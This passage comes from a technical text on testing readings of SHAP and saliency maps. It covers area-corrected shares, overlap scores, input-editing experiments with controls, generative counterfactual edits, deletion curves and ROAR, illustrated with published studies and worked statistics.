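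Adding absolute values can also make an object's share look too small. Imagine a picture of 10,000 pixels in which the network uses only a red square of 300 pixels, each with a SHAP value of 0.002. The other 9,700 pixels have true values of zero, but the software's estimates are off by an average of 0.0005 in either direction. The square's values add up to 0.6 and the absolute errors on the background add up to 4.85, so the square's share is only 11% instead of 100%. Adding the signed values in each area before taking the absolute value would cancel most of the errors, but it would also cancel genuine positive values against genuine negative ones.

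### Vehicles in photographs

The second image experiment used VOC2006, a collection of photographs with boxes around vehicles, people and animals. Cinà and colleagues trained a network to classify the photographs by whether they contained a vehicle, and its accuracy was 87.6%. They then varied the cut-off for the share inside the boxes. The median distance was about 0.45 when the reference maps had a share of at least 90%, and about the same when they had a share below 10%. They conclude that the network focuses substantially on the objects, as desired, and that context plays no role.

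The two distances give a rough estimate of the typical share. If a reference map has a share of 95% and the median distance is 0.45, the median share must be 50%. A reference map with a share of 5% gives the same answer. Over the whole range of possible references, the median share lies between about 45% and 55%.

In a typical photograph, about half the absolute SHAP value was inside the boxes. That is a substantial contribution from the objects, but it does not support the claim that context plays no role. Some of the value outside the boxes may be estimation error, so the network could depend on the objects more than the share suggests.

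### Correcting for area

A share is hard to interpret without the object's area. If an object fills 3% of an image and the contribution is spread evenly, the object receives 3% of it. Dividing the object's share of the contribution by its share of the area gives its concentration:

| Share of the image's area | Share of the contribution | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 2 |
| 6% | 6% | 1 |
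| 12% | 6% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |

A share of 6% can therefore be twice an object's even share or half of it. Cinà and colleagues do not report the objects' areas in either experiment. If the red shapes filled 3% of their pictures and the boxes in VOC2006 filled half of theirs, the network that Cinà and colleagues criticise would concentrate more on its object than the one they approve of.

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) had already corrected for area in LRP maps. It divided the average contribution per pixel outside an object's box by the average inside it, so a high ratio means the classifier uses a lot of context. If the box covers 3% of the image and contains 6% of the total contribution, the ratio is about 0.48.

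Bach and colleagues compared a deep network with an older kind of classifier, which summarises small image patches, on 20 classes of photographs. The older classifier generally used more context, especially water for boats and sky for aeroplanes. They caution that a box around a slanted object, such as an aeroplane taking off, also contains a lot of background, so sky inside that box counts as part of the aeroplane.

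They also averaged whole maps over each class. For horses, the older classifier was nearly as accurate as the deep network, but its average map was brightest in the bottom left corner, where some of the photographs had a copyright tag. Averaging revealed the tag because it was always in about the same place. A dog's ears appear in different places in different photographs, so an average map would blur them. Masks solve this problem, but only for objects that somebody has thought to outline.

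Concentration can reach 33 for an object that fills 3% of the image but only 2 for one that fills half, so small objects can dominate an average over many images. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) leaves out images in which the box covers a third or more of the area. It also rejects the share of attribution inside the box as a measure, because a few pixels with extreme values can dominate the sum. Instead, it counts how many of the n highest-ranked pixels lie inside the box, where n is the number of pixels in the box. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) defines both measures, calling the share relevance mass accuracy and the rank-based measure relevance rank accuracy.

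Ranking the pixels reduces the influence of extreme values, but it needs the same correction for box size, since a random ranking would place 3% of the top pixels in a box that fills 3% of the image. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) objects that a single cut-off also leaves out how the rest of the attribution is distributed, and varies the cut-off instead.

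An even spread is only a rough standard of comparison. With a black baseline, an exact SHAP map leaves the background of MALeViC pictures blank, as it does for MNIST digits, so the shapes would get all the contribution from any network that responded to them. A better standard is the object's average share for a randomized network, which annotators can also use as a control.

### Overlap with a human outline

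Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, score maps by overlap instead of share. Let G be the pixels that a person has marked as relevant and S the pixels that the map highlights. They use three measures:

- IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|, the area common to both divided by the area covered by either;
- ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|, the fraction of the marked area that the map highlights;
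- saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|, the fraction of the highlighted area that the person marked.

Suppose a person marks 200 pixels as an ear, and the map highlights 1,000 pixels, 150 of them on the ear. The ground truth coverage is 0.75, the saliency coverage is 0.15, and the IoU is 0.14. The map highlights most of the ear, but 85% of the highlighted pixels are outside it.

Boggust and colleagues combine these scores with the correctness of the prediction to sort images into eight groups.

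| Overlap | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |

Some of the category names imply more than the scores show. For example, an image of a snowmobile falls under "sufficient context" because the map highlights a helmet. Testing whether the helmet is sufficient would require changing the image and running the network again.

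Sorting can still reveal a pattern that a few chosen maps would miss. A dermatologist spent 30 minutes using LIME maps grouped in this way to examine a network that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. For many correct predictions, the maps highlighted surrounding skin or artefacts. The dermatologist tolerated a few such images but said "I would discard the model" on seeing how many there were.

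The dermatologist still had to interpret the groups. When maps highlighted the lesion and the skin around it, the dermatologist wondered whether the network had detected subtle changes that doctors miss, since cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge. The same maps could also come from a network that used irrelevant skin.

To use these measures with SHAP, a user must choose which pixels count as highlighted. Boggust and colleagues used the five segments with the strongest positive effect for LIME, and all pixels more than one standard deviation above the mean for gradients. They describe the method as robust to this choice. But five large segments cover more of the image than five small ones and are more likely to include the ear by chance. A map that highlights a random 40% of the image will cover about 40% of the ear.

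In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan averaged such scores over a whole dataset and tested them on a planted shortcut. They trained two networks on MNIST digits with a small coloured square added to the corner. The square's colour gave away the digit in one network's training data and was random in the other's. Both networks were at least 98% accurate on images with the shortcut.

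| Strongest pixel in the map | Network trained with random colours | Network trained with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| On the digit | 69.9% of images | 4.8% of images |
| On the coloured square | 0% of images | 93.7% of images |

The averages clearly separate the two networks, but they come from plain gradients, not SHAP, and the colour shortcut lay well away from the digit. If the colour had been on the digit itself, the score could have been high for both networks.

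### Comparing two networks

Overlap can also show whether two networks use the same parts of an image, without anybody outlining an object. In *On the effects of emulated quantum layers on CNN performance and explainability*, Rubiños Rodríguez, Ottavianelli and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary image network with one that had a simulated quantum circuit in place of a layer. Both classified 64-by-64-pixel retinal scans. For each design, they trained ten networks from different random seeds, rescaled the networks' absolute SHAP maps of the same scan so that each map counted equally, and added the maps up. They then coloured the top 2% or 10% of pixels, using one colour for each design and a third for the overlap.

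Despite its name, |SHAP|IoU produces a picture of one scan rather than a score. Summing over ten seeds makes the picture less dependent on one training run, but the sum describes the design rather than any network a hospital might use. If one of the ten networks relied on the edge of the scan, the sum could hide this. The picture also ignores signs, so two networks can appear to agree on a patch that raises one network's output and lowers the other's.

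Across the whole test set, Rubiños Rodríguez and colleagues measured how far, on average, the positive SHAP value in one map would have to move to match the other. The distance was 0.066 of the image's width (about 4.2 pixels) for networks trained on 1,000 scans and 0.045 (about 2.9 pixels) for those trained on 30,000. These distances are small on a scale that runs to 1.39, but even maps of different scans were only 0.088 (5.7 pixels) apart, probably because the retina is in much the same place in every scan.

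The distance was 25% smaller than for different scans after training on 1,000 scans, and 49% smaller after training on 30,000. The researchers acknowledge that the results after training on 1,000 scans overlap considerably with those for different scans. Without this comparison, a reader could have mistaken the retina's similar position across scans for agreement between the networks.

### Errors that remain in a large sample

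Scoring every image prevents cherry-picking, as long as the report includes all the scores. The report can still use maps to illustrate them. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) sorts maps by score, divides them into percentile ranges and shows the average map for each range, so readers see the worst maps as well as the best. Its score uses only positive attributions, so it is undefined for a map that has none. A SHAP report that uses this score should say how many images it left out for this reason.

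Scoring also turns a vague claim into one that can fail a test, but how much we learn from the result depends on the choice of A. Cinà and colleagues illustrate this with two language models that answered questions about a passage. They trained one only on questions whose answer was in the first sentence, so they knew it was biased towards that sentence. The first sentence typically received about half the SHAP contribution or more in the biased model, and mostly 10% to 20% in the other.

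When both models found an answer that was in the first sentence, their scores looked similar, so only questions with the answer elsewhere could reveal the bias. Similarly, someone who suspects that a network recognises wolves by the snow should score maps of huskies on snow, where a sound network and a faulty one ought to differ.

If every map misrepresents the network in the same way, scoring more images won't correct the error. With a black baseline, the maps for the earlier detector of dark lesions would give the lesion a share of 0% in all of 10,000 images of black lesions, and the hypothesis that the network uses the lesion would have a validity of zero. Cinà and colleagues and Boggust and colleagues both state that their methods assume some degree of faithfulness.

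## Testing a reading by changing the input

Changing the picture and running the network again can reveal an error that scoring thousands of maps would miss because all of them share it. If a network recognises dogs by their ears, altering the ears should change its answers more than altering another part of the picture to the same degree. The map supplies only the idea for the test, so the test works the same way for SHAP as for any other attribution method.

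### Claims about game-playing agents

Researchers who interpret maps have often skipped this test. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers for claims about agents, programs that learn to play video games from the screen image. In 11 of the papers, they found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

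In one of three experiments, an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man seemed to have memorised its route. Researchers added a pellet beside the route, and the agent left it there. An agent playing Space Invaders seemed to have a habit of shooting from the left. When researchers turned the triangle of enemy ships upside down, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear them. Researchers also suspected that an agent playing Seaquest had not learned to surface for oxygen, so they ran it several times and found that it mostly died of suffocation. All three experiments supported the researchers' readings, though researchers may be less likely to publish a reading that failed.

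Some of the other claims were too vague to fail any test. One paper stated that an agent noticed a diver on the screen but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues see no clear way to disprove a misunderstanding. They recommend a fixed form for such claims:

concept X is salient ⟹ the agent has learned representation R, resulting in behaviour B

In this form, the claim about the diver could become "divers are salient, so the agent has learned to treat them as enemies and will shoot at a diver as often as at an enemy in the same place". A researcher can test this by swapping the diver and the enemy and counting how often the agent shoots at each.

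The result of the test depends on what else the change affects. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by whether each alters the pixels, the game state (the game's own record of positions and scores) and the concept the claim is about.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changes | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for people to notice |
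| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Changes | Same | Reflecting the board across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Changes | Moving the player to a new position |

Most saliency methods distort the image, for example by blurring a patch, which can produce screens that would never appear in the game. Atrey and colleagues therefore edited the game state, using versions of two Atari games that allow this. They computed three kinds of saliency map, none of them SHAP. Jacobian maps use gradients, perturbation maps blur small regions, and object maps cover an object with the background colour.

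The first test was on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The maps highlighted the gap, or tunnel, that forms in the wall, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the wall moves sideways. Instead, it evidently depended on location, weakening when the bricks moved left and strengthening when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, but moving it and the ball to the far left did not restore the original pattern.

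This result is evidence against reading the highlight as a sign that the agent recognises tunnels in general. It is weaker evidence about where the agent aims, because the experiment measured the highlight and not where the agent sent the ball. An agent that aimed only at tunnels on the right could have produced similar maps.

The second test used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the agent for 1,000 steps, averaging over 50 samples. The table shows how closely changes in the agent's reward correlated with changes in the highlight on the object maps.

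| Change to the displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 |
| Replaced by a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 |
| Fixed at one value between 0 and 200 | 0.04 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.12 |

Every change affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, but the maps highlighted the score about as strongly as before. The paper's text describes all but one of the correlations as statistically insignificant, while its table gives p-values below 0.001 for all but the fixed score. The correlations are weak in either case, so the maps were a poor guide to how the agent would behave.

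The experiment supports part of the reading. The agent played differently when only the displayed score changed, so it must have responded to the score. It is still unknown whether the agent used the score to guide its route, because a score that falls from 3,000 never occurs in normal play and the agent may have reacted badly to an unfamiliar screen.

The third test concerned Amidar, where enemies seemed to be highlighted more strongly when they were close to the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues measured the distances over 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies closer or farther away. They report no correlation in either case between distance and how strongly the enemies were highlighted.

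Their own results are less clear-cut. In ordinary play, the perturbation maps highlighted closer enemies somewhat more, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one was statistically significant. This is a better argument for experiments than the paper's own account, because it suggests that observers saw a real pattern that distance did not cause. For example, closer enemies may have tended to be in certain parts of the maze.

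Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. Their survey is relevant to SHAP because people can write untestable claims about any kind of map. Their three tests are less relevant because they used other saliency methods and agents trained in only one way. The object maps are the closest to SHAP, but they show the effect of hiding an object while everything else is visible, whereas SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of hidden and visible features.

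### Readings that experiments confirmed

The best-known confirmed reading is of the copyright tag that stood out on the average horse map of Bach and colleagues' older classifier. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports such tags in about a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection. Its maps were made with LRP, not SHAP.

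Researchers tested the reading by removing the tag from a horse photograph, after which the classifier no longer classified it as a horse. They also added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, and the classifier then classified that picture as a horse. For comparison, they ran a deep network on a horse photograph with and without the tag. Its output stayed virtually the same, so removing the tag had not simply spoiled the picture.

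These tests are convincing for the pictures shown, but Lapuschkin and colleagues demonstrate the effect on individual examples and don't report how often the answer changed. The meadow may also have raised the "horse" score enough for the tag to change the answer, although it cannot explain the difference by itself because it was there with and without the tag. A test on several hundred ordinary car photographs would show how often the tag is enough.

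The same study confirmed a less obvious reading. The deep network needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue. People had inspected maps for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong. Lapuschkin and colleagues then used a program to group similar maps, and one group for "aeroplane" highlighted the padding. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

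A confirmed reading applies only to the model tested. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a different kind of model, trained to treat horses as anomalies, whose maps also mark the watermark. The earlier experiment makes it plausible that this model relies on the watermark but does not confirm it, since one of the two classifiers it tested ignored the watermark.

### A procedure for an image classifier

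Classifiers are easier to test than game-playing agents because each picture gets a single answer. A test could follow these steps:

1. Write down the prediction, with the class, the size of the effect that would support the claim and the size that would count against it.
2. Take new images, not the ones whose maps suggested the reading.
3. Remove the feature from images that have it.
4. Add the feature to images that lack it.
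5. Make an equally large edit of the same kind that leaves the feature alone, as a control.
6. Compare how often the answer changes, and by how much the score changes.

A reader might see red on a metal tag in the SHAP maps for "pneumonia" of several chest X-rays and claim that the network relies on the tag. The reader predicts that adding the tag will change the answer to "pneumonia" at least 20 percentage points more often than adding a neutral patch. To test this, the reader collects 400 X-rays that lack the tag and that the network does not classify as pneumonia, then splits them at random into two groups of 200. One group gets the tag, and the other gets a neutral patch of the same size in the same place.

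| Edit | Changed to "pneumonia" | Unchanged | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 124 | 76 | 62% |
| Neutral patch | 6 | 194 | 3% |

The difference is 62 − 3 = 59 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 200) ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in either direction, from about 52 to 66 points. The whole interval is above 20, so the result supports the claim. If the whole interval had been below 20, the claim would have failed, and if it had included 20, the reader would have needed more images.

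*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, uses a similar rule. It counts a feature as exploited only if removing it lowers the probability of the suspected label by more than a set margin and the drop is statistically significant. Changes in probability show the size of an effect better than counts of changed answers do, because a rise from 49% to 51% can change the answer, while a much larger rise from 1% to 45% may not.

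A computer can also make each edit on a separate copy of every X-ray, so the reader does not have to split the images. Suppose that among 200 X-rays, the model's output changes only with the tag edit for 120, only with the patch edit for 2, with both for 4 and with neither for 74. The difference is again 59 points with a margin of 7, but this test needs only half as many X-rays.

The result shows that adding the tag often changes the answer, but not which property of the tag matters. The network might respond to any bright object in the corner. To test this, the reader could add an equally bright tag with scrambled letters to a third group of 200 X-rays. If 110 of those answers changed to "pneumonia", the real tag's rate would be only 7 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The reader should then leave the letters out of the claim and refer only to "a bright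 object in the corner".

Removing the tag instead tests whether the network needs it to reach its answer. Suppose the reader covers the tag in 100 tagged X-rays that the network classifies as pneumonia, and 30 answers change. In another 100, covering an equal area in a different corner changes 4. The difference of 26 points is much less than 59, but the two results are compatible because many of the tagged X-rays may also show signs of the disease, so the network can reach the same answer without the tag.

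Each test can detect an effect that the other misses. In the earlier "either" model, removing the ear changes nothing, but adding it to a picture with neither feature changes the answer. In the "both" model, only removing the ear changes the answer.

The conclusion also covers only X-rays like those in the sample. Images from another hospital, with different equipment and tags, would need a separate test.

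### Three ways an edit can mislead

The first danger is that the network fails because the edited image looks unlike anything in its training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it in that form.

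A grey square over a dog's ear does far less damage, but it can still introduce edges and colours that affect the score. The control edit measures this effect if it is equally disruptive, so a grey square on a grey wall is a poor control for one on a brown dog. Removing the ear in two or three different ways also helps, because the methods are unlikely to introduce the same artefact.

At least one of those ways should differ from the SHAP map's baseline. If the reader covers the ear in the same photograph with the explainer's blur, the test repeats one of the comparisons used to compute the SHAP value. It can show that the ear matters less when everything else is visible, but not that there is a problem with the blur.

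An edit can also change several things at once. Replacing the snow behind a wolf with grass changes the brightness, colour and texture of the background. If the answer changes from "wolf" to "husky", the background matters, but the network may be responding to brightness rather than snow. Replacing the snow with white sand would help separate the two.

Redundant features cause the opposite problem, because the network may rely on a feature and still give the same answer without it. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) allows for this when testing written explanations from models that answer questions about pictures. If a model's explanation for recognising a car lists the headlights, tyres and windscreen, removing the headlights need not change the answer. The model fails only if its new explanation still mentions the headlights, or if its answer no longer fits the edited picture.

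An image classifier gives no written explanation to check, so the tester has to remove the features in every combination. This takes 8 versions of each picture for three features and 1,024 for ten. Adding a feature to images that lack the other candidate features is often more informative, but it is harder to add a convincing ear to an animal than to paste a tag on an X-ray.

### Generative image editing

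Image generators can make more natural edits, such as replacing an ear with fur. Researchers use them in two ways. In the more common approach, the classifier guides the edit. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how to do this with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The model can start from a partly noisy copy of a photograph and, at each step, move the picture towards a different class while keeping its structure.

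Editing a photograph slightly until the network classifies it differently can suggest what the network relies on, but someone still has to compare the two pictures and name the difference, which invites the same mistakes as reading a SHAP map. The edit may also have changed many things at once. To test a reading, it is better to choose the feature first, then change it and see how the network's output changes.

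Singhal and Rai (2026), in *CPathOGen*, take this second approach with microscope images of breast tissue. They point out that a highlighted tumour region could matter because of the size of its nuclei, the density of immune cells, the stain or a scanner fault. Their diffusion model, trained on 1.4 million image tiles from 1,114 patients, has separate controls for cell arrangement, nuclear shape and stain colour. They generate two images from the same random noise but change one control between them, for example to make the nuclei larger.

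They then measure the cells in the generated images to check that the change happened. For each requested arrangement of cells, they generate eight candidates and keep the one that fits best. They choose without looking at the output of the network under test, because otherwise they might keep images that happened to produce the expected answer.

Generated images still differ from real ones. Singhal and Rai use the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how far apart two collections of images are. The distance was 16.4 between two sets of real tiles and 36.7 between generated and real tiles, even after selection. Comparing two generated images reduces the problem because both have much the same flaws, but the network may still respond differently to real tissue.

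Singhal and Rai also compare a network's sensitivity to biological changes with its sensitivity to changes in the stain. This control is useful because a network that reacts more to the stain than to the cells is probably unreliable. But the ratio of the two sensitivities depends on the size of each edit, and no amount of extra staining obviously equals a given change in the arrangement of the cells.

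Other image generators need similar checks. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) notes that earlier systems for generating counterfactual images often altered other attributes by mistake when they changed one. A system that makes a face look older might also remove some of its hair, and a tester could then mistake a network's response to the hair loss for a response to age.

Ding and colleagues made their edits with two commercial editors, FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, and checked them automatically with other programs. These programs outline the object that should change and compare the pictures before and after. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it did. Almost a third of the background may therefore change, so a much stricter limit on changes outside the outline would be safer for testing a claim about one feature of a photograph.

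The results exclude edits that fail twice. This is reasonable, but it means the results mostly cover features that are easy to edit. The best of the six models tested averaged 0.60 out of 1 for giving answers and explanations that fitted the edited pictures. Ding and colleagues caution that an explanation that passes may still not be faithful, because passing means only that the tests found no inconsistency.

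*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes another system, which automates the whole procedure from forming a hypothesis to testing it. A language model looks at the images with the highest scores for a class, suggests what the network relies on, and edits or generates images to test the suggestion. It then requests a second set of images, some with the suspected feature and some without. If the network's average scores for the two kinds of image are too close, the language model revises its hypothesis and tries again. Most runs took two to four rounds.

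In one example, the system's explanation was that a network recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. The new images did not support this, because pictures of children interacting with the bears scored highest. A person who stopped after the first few images would have kept the wrong explanation.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 130 models with known dependencies, then used it to study two widely used models. They found that CLIP recognised teachers partly by classroom backgrounds and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The known dependencies were simpler than those in an ordinary network, because a separate program lowered a model's score whenever the chosen attribute was missing. The system's final check also compares separately generated images rather than edited versions of the same image. Classroom pictures may contain desks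 and pupils as well as the background, so the comparison cannot show which of these matters.

A reader of SHAP maps could test a hypothesis from a map in the same way. With any editing program, a useful control is to regenerate the region around the ear but leave an ear there. If the network's score falls as much as it does when the ear disappears, the editing itself is responsible for the drop.

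### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion and insertion tests mentioned earlier also change the input, but they evaluate how a map ranks all its regions. Plotting the network's score after each step gives a curve, usually summarized by the area under it, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

In the first section's dog photograph, the score was 0.9 with the ear and collar visible, 0.5 with only the ear, 0.3 with only the collar and 0.1 with neither. The photograph could also contain a sofa and a wall that have no effect on the score. One map ranks the ear first, then the collar, the sofa and the wall. Another ranks them in the opposite order.

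| Test and order | Score after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, ear first | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Deletion, wall first | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, ear first | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, wall first | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.25 |

The area is the average height of the curve, which is drawn with straight lines between the points. The map that ranks the ear first does clearly better on both tests.

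A good result supports the ranking of the regions but not the names that a reader gives them. The curves also provide little evidence about any single region, because the program hides the regions cumulatively. When it hides the fifth region, four others are already hidden, and the network may be reacting to those.

These tests favor SHAP if they hide regions using SHAP's own baseline. SHAP calculates its values by hiding regions in the same way, so a good score is partly a check that the software did the calculation correctly.

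### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to deal with unnatural images. They compute an attribution map for every image in the training and test sets, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. They train five networks for each attribution method and each percentage of pixels replaced. The more the new networks' accuracy falls, the better the method identified informative pixels.

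An artificial example shows why the model is retrained after features are removed. Only 4 of the example's 16 features contain any information about the answer, and the worst possible ranking puts those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy falls early, which makes this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy does not fall until 75% of the features are gone and removal reaches the informative ones.

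Hooker and colleagues found that gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than a random ranking on three large collections of photographs. Two methods that combine several noisy maps, VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, did much better. They did not test SHAP, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* tested Deep SHAP on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. When pixels were removed in the order Deep SHAP ranked them, accuracy did not fall until 70% were gone, whereas the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highly did prove important.

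The shape of the removed area also affects the score, which may partly explain Deep SHAP's apparently poor result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed either random pixels or a single random rectangle from bird photographs, without using any information from the network. The table gives the accuracy after retraining.

| Share of the picture removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
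|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

ROAR favours maps with large, smooth patches over maps with scattered pixels, because a new network can predict a missing pixel from its neighbours but cannot predict a whole missing object, such as a bird. Blurring a finished map improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the network. Deep SHAP's poor result could therefore be due at least partly to its speckled maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* found that smoothing its own method's maps brought their results close to Grad-CAM's.

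The same finding means that the control edit in an ordinary editing test needs to match the main edit in shape as well as area. If the main edit covers an ear with one solid patch, removing an equal number of scattered pixels from the background would not be a fair comparison.

Song and colleagues also prove that a map can get a better ROAR score by ignoring the network. Suppose each picture has two pixels and the correct label depends only on the first, but a network relies on the second. A faithful map of that network marks the second pixel, yet a new network trained without that pixel can still predict the label from the first. A map that always marks the first pixel would get a better score, although it is wrong about the original network.

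ROAR is therefore of little use for testing a reading of a particular network. Suppose a network relies on dogs' ears, and a researcher removes the ears from all the pictures and trains a new network on them. The new network may learn to use tails and be just as accurate. That result would show that the pictures contain other useful features, not that the original network ignored ears. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different network from the one that produced the maps, and that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are removed.

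### Querying the network repeatedly

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau and colleagues, proves that SHAP values alone cannot guarantee better answers than guessing about how small changes to the input affect the output. The paper proposes testing the network directly. To find out whether the output changes when a pixel varies within a certain range, a user tries n random values in that range and concludes that the network is sensitive to the pixel if the output changes noticeably for any of them.

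This test never raises a false alarm about a network whose output stays the same throughout the range. The probability that it detects a sensitive network is

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output that matters to the user, δ is how far the pixel may vary, and L is the steepest slope that the network's output can have. The slope matters because a function that cannot rise or fall too steeply cannot have an arbitrarily narrow peak. Random values are therefore likely to find any peak sooner or later.

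If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, each query has a 40% chance of detecting the change. Five queries give a sensitivity of 92%, because 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 10-pixel watermark would require roughly 20,000 queries for a sensitivity of over 90%. The calculation also requires a limit on the slope, which users of a trained image network rarely know.

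The amount of computation is high because it covers every possible combination of small changes to the pixels. A reader who wants to know whether a tag matters can instead compare the network's output with the whole tag present and with it absent. The test on 400 X-rays needs two runs of the network for each image, one before the edit and one after. That is 800 runs in total, fewer than the Partition explainer uses by default to draw two SHAP maps.
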